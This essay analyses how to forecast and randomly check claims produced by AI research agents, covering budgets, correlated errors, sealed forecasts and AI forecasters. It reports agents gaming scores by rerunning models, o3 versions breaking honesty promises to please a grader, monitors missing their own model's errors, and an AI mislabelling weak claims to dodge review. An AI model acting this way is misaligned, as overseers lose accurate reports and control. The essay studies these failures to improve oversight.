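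Nobody has published a count of the claims AI systems produce in either field, and the laboratories' figures cover all their AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

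Outsiders can confirm little of this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The figures also measure activity rather than findings. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

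In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for ways to fix ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The agents produced 1,601 training methods. Experienced safety researchers also submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

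### Who reviews the work

In that study, AI systems did most of the reviewing. One monitor read each method's code for banned shortcuts before training, and another compared the code with the agent's write-up. A third looked through the agents' records afterwards and found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance.

The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed its own characteristic mistakes. People could review a random sample of the methods that passed. If they reviewed 300 and found no cheating, the organiser could be 95% confident that the monitors had missed cheating in fewer than about 1% of all the methods that passed.

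Human time would limit a fuller review more than computing time. Each method trained for about half an hour on one processor, so retraining all 1,601 would take roughly 800 processor-hours. Having a person spend an hour reviewing each one, at the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers, would cost about $240,000. Reviewing a random 5% would cost $12,000.

Anthropic also uses an automated reviewer for changes to its code. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code, and says people are still better at choosing which results to trust.

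### What would count as a check

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people forecast three kinds of reproducibility in AI research: whether the original code gives the same result, whether the method works on different data, and whether the main claim survives a new implementation on different data. Safety research needs similar distinctions, plus a category for arguments that no experiment can settle:

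| Example of a claim | Possible check | Is the check good enough to settle a bet? |
|---|---|---|
| A training method halves a model's rate of sycophantic answers | Rerun the code | Yes, with an agreed margin |
| The method also works on larger models | Repeat the experiment on a named model | Yes, with an agreed model and margin |
| One pattern in a model's internal activity makes it refuse harmful requests | Reimplement the analysis from its description | For the measured effect, but not for what the pattern means |
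| Honest answers in tests show that a model has no hidden aims | Expert deliberation | There is no accepted check |

A rerun should use fresh random settings, because the best result of many attempts is usually partly luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The top score will then be about 5 points too high on average, and a rerun will probably fall short of it even if no one cheated.

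Repeating an experiment on a different model can give a different result from rerunning it on the original one. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". A claim could therefore pass a check on the models in the experiment and still fail on larger ones.

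Reimplementing an interpretability result can settle whether an effect exists. For example, a second team could remove the pattern in the table and see whether the model stops refusing. The two teams might still disagree about whether the pattern represents harm, a rule against certain topics or something else, and no standard experiment decides such questions.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research tasks without clear success criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These include deciding what a laboratory test implies about a more advanced model, combining many findings into one safety assessment, and choosing which research to pursue.

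An expert panel could still give a verdict to settle bets, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion. The organiser could give the same arguments to two separate panels. Frequent disagreement would show that the verdicts were too unreliable to use, but agreement wouldn't prove them right, because experts can share a bias. Forecasts on an argument that no one will judge can't be scored.

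### A budget for 10,000 claims

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A programme has 10,000 claims that someone could check, and it sorts them by importance before forecasting begins:

| Tier | Claims | Chance of a check | Checks | Payment multiplier (1/π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 200 |
| Influential | 900 | 5% | 45 | 20 |
| A decision depends on it | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2 |

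That makes 140 checks. If 30% of the claims in each tier would fail, these are the standard errors of the estimated failure rates, compared with 140 checks drawn evenly from all the claims:

| Estimate | Even draw | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 claims | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Routine claims | 4.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Influential claims | 13 points | 6.7 points |
| Claims that decisions depend on | No useful estimate | 4.6 points |

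The overall estimate becomes less precise, roughly matching an even draw of 55 claims, because only 45 checks now represent 90% of the claims. In return, the programme checks half of the 100 claims that decisions depend on and should find about 15 of the 30 that would fail. An even draw would usually check only one or two of those 100 claims, and about two-thirds of the time it would find none of the failures.

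Besides adding error, the three-tier plan may take more time than the even draw, because important claims can take longer to check. Suppose a check takes 2 hours for a routine claim, 20 hours for an influential one and 100 hours for one that a decision depends on. The three-tier plan then takes about 6,000 hours, compared with about 640 for the even draw. A laboratory that only wanted to know its overall failure rate would get a far better estimate by spending those 6,000 hours on about 1,300 evenly drawn checks.

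The multipliers make the expected reward the same for every claim, so routine claims receive 90% of the forecasting money on average. An organiser who wants forecasters to take more care over important claims can raise the basic payment for that tier.

The authors shouldn't choose the tiers, because an AI system that wanted to avoid scrutiny could label its weakest claims routine. Bowkis and colleagues see a similar problem with asking an agent to pick the key papers for a safety assessment, since people then have to trust its judgement.

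A 50% chance of a check is hard to defend when a decision can't be reversed, because half of the claims behind the decision go unchecked. Checking all 100 claims in that tier would add 50 checks and reduce the tier's multiplier to 1.

### When one model writes many of the claims

Ten claims written by one model may all fail for the same reason. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that their agents tended to settle on one approach to each fault. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the same earlier paper. A flaw in that approach could affect nearly all of those methods.

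Suppose that checks come in groups of m claims by the same author, and that the correlation between any two outcomes in a group is ρ. The number of independent checks that would give the same precision is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of checks. With ρ at 0.3, 200 checks are worth:

| How the checks are spread | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|
| 200 groups, one check each | 200 |
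| 100 groups, two checks each | 154 |
| 20 groups, ten checks each | 54 |
| 4 groups, 50 checks each | 13 |

With 20 groups, the standard error of a 30% failure rate is 6.2 percentage points instead of 3.2. Checking more claims in the same 20 groups would hardly help, because those groups can never provide more information than about 67 independent checks.

Checking claims in groups saves work, since someone who has got one project's code running can test nine more of its claims with little extra work. But claims from the same project tend to be right or wrong together, so the extra checks add less information. Drawing claims at random from the whole set avoids most of this loss. If 10,000 claims came from 1,000 groups of ten, most of the 200 drawn would be from different groups, and the sample would be worth about 190 independent checks. However, even a complete check of one model's claims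 would provide little evidence about how often the next model makes mistakes.

Shared mistakes matter even more when someone combines the findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). If each paper had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about six in a million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

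Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes giving agents different starting points so they wouldn't all pursue nearly identical ideas. This makes the research more varied, but agents running on the same model may still overlook the same errors.

### Does a scoring rule work on an AI forecaster?

An AI system could forecast all 10,000 claims with little compute, but it has no use for prize money. The organiser could instead use the system's score as a training reward, a track record, or a basis for deciding how much to use the system in future.

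Training fits the theory most closely. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so a reward based on the Brier score favours accurate probabilities whether or not the model has preferences. Checking only a random sample of claims doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected reward.

140 results are very few to train on, and the multipliers make them less informative. The 45 routine results would have 90% of the total weight, so a few surprises could dominate the training. Developers sometimes cap large rewards to keep training stable, but a cap here would reward some dishonest forecasts. Suppose the reward for a routine claim is 200 × (1 − Brier score), capped at 100. Any forecast between about 30% and 70% then gets the full 100 whatever the outcome. A model whose actual estimate is 90% would expect about 94 for reporting 90% and 100 for reporting 50%. A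 smaller multiplier would be safer, and it still rewards honesty when the tiers are fixed in advance.

Developers could train forecasters on older experiments with known results and save the new checks for testing them. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training models to predict experimental results, but warn that such training is only as good as the experiments. A model that learns to predict the outcomes of honesty tests may learn little about honesty if the tests don't measure it well.

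Using a track record doesn't require the model to respond to rewards, because the organiser just gives more weight to systems that have forecast well. But with 140 evenly drawn checks and the same variation as in the earlier examples, the organiser would need a difference of about 0.035 between two systems' average Brier scores to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer may also replace the system before it has built up a record, and good scores for one version don't guarantee that the next will be as accurate.

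Promising to use a model more often is an effective incentive only if the model cares about being used. That would be a worrying trait in a system that judges safety research, because the system could have its own reasons to influence the results.

### Models that learn to please a grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that training can teach a model to pursue whatever it thinks its grader wants. The evidence comes from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

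For each version, they trained two copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
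|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 points. In coding tests about matters such as punctuation style, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. These results come from one training run, and safety training might have changed them.

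This behaviour is partly useful for a forecasting programme. A model that optimises for a high score has an incentive to forecast honestly if the check is sound and the scoring rule is proper. If an expert panel decides the result, however, the model has an incentive to predict what will persuade the panel. And if it predicts that nobody will ever check a certain kind of claim, the score gives it no incentive to be accurate on those claims.

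Good scores on checked claims can't show that a forecaster is reliable on claims it expects to go unchecked. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike when the grader rewards the right answer. Adapting their method, an organiser could train one copy of a forecaster to believe that checks cover interpretability claims and another to believe that they don't. If the copies gave different forecasts on those claims, the organiser would have reason to distrust the forecasts wherever the forecaster thought a check was unlikely.

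### Forecasters related to the author

A forecaster from the same model family as a claim's author may miss the author's mistakes. Random checks can reveal this only if the checker catches those mistakes.

Suppose that 30% of claims are false, and that the author, the forecaster and the AI system doing the checks all overlook the errors in a third of those. The checks will show a failure rate of 20%. A forecaster who was confident that the claims with overlooked errors would pass will get an almost perfect score on them. Doubling the number of checks would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but would not correct for the overlooked errors.

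People or models from another developer should therefore do some of the checks. The organiser can compare their verdicts with the related system's on the same claims, and compare the scores of related and unrelated forecasters. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues, so removing the author's name may not keep a forecaster impartial.

### Sealed forecasts and a public draw

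An AI laboratory may be the author of the research, the developer of the forecaster and the organiser of the checks. Outsiders then need a way to confirm that nobody changed the forecasts or chose convenient claims. One procedure would be:

1. The organiser publishes the list of claims, the check for each, and its chance of selection, and saves copies of the code and data.
2. Each forecaster submits one file of forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
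3. The organiser publishes a digital fingerprint of each file, which would no longer match if anyone altered it. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could discover a forecast by trying every percentage from 0 to 100.
4. After the deadline, a public source of random numbers that the organiser named in advance, such as a lottery drawing, determines which claims to check.
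5. The organiser opens the files and publishes the result for every selected claim, including checks that nobody could finish.

Each forecaster is limited to one file because a developer could otherwise seal a hundred sets of forecasts and reveal only the most accurate. The draw has to come last so that authors can't tidy up only the claims that someone will check. If AI agents work on the same computers, the organiser also has to prevent them from accessing the sealed files.

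Chen, Wen and Kirchner used part of this procedure. Their agents had to describe each method before training, and the system froze the description before any result was available, which made it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. However, the agents didn't have to give a probability that the method would work.

Nobody has published a trial of partial resolution on AI safety research, with either human or AI forecasters. The 1,601 frozen descriptions would suit a first trial because they contain no results. Forecasters who hadn't seen the scores could predict whether each method would beat the untrained model on a new test. The organiser could run that test on every method, so the trial could also compare full payment with random payment.

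### Rare errors, late results and neglected ideas

Random checks could miss the few errors that matter most. Suppose five of the 10,000 claims contain a dangerous mistake. An even draw of 140 claims has a 7% chance of including at least one of them. The three-tier draw has a 97% chance if all five are among the claims that decisions depend on, but 2.5% if all five are in the routine tier.

A programme therefore also needs targeted checks, but it should leave them out of the random sample when estimating failure rates and paying forecasters. *Alignment is not solved* suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would expose lucky results, but not a mistake that every copy of the model makes. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Random selection helps because it doesn't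 depend on what reviewers suspect, but the check must still be able to find the error.

Another objection is that results will arrive too late. Replications in SCORE took about a year, and a developer could release several models in that time. Many checks of alignment methods are much faster, since retraining one of the small models above takes half an hour. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that measuring them will take many long runs. Late results can still improve later forecasts, but they can't undo the release of a dangerous model. Before releasing a model that might be dangerous, the developer should wait for the checks, and use forecasts to choose what to check first.

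The objection about conceptual work is harder to answer. If money and computing time go to claims with measurable results, researchers will produce more such claims and fewer arguments about what the measurements mean. The 1,601 methods were all attempts to improve scores on existing tests. The title of another version of that paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes this limitation explicit.

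Some conceptual arguments make predictions that an experiment could test. For example, someone who argues that honesty training will carry over to longer tasks can say in advance what a particular model should do. Bowkis and colleagues caution that breaking an argument into smaller questions still leaves some that need judgement, such as how much an experiment reveals about a future model. *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic and suggests that developers could collect examples of good research judgement and train models on them. Until someone shows that this works, a programme would do better to fund conceptual research separately and not rank it by forecasting scores.
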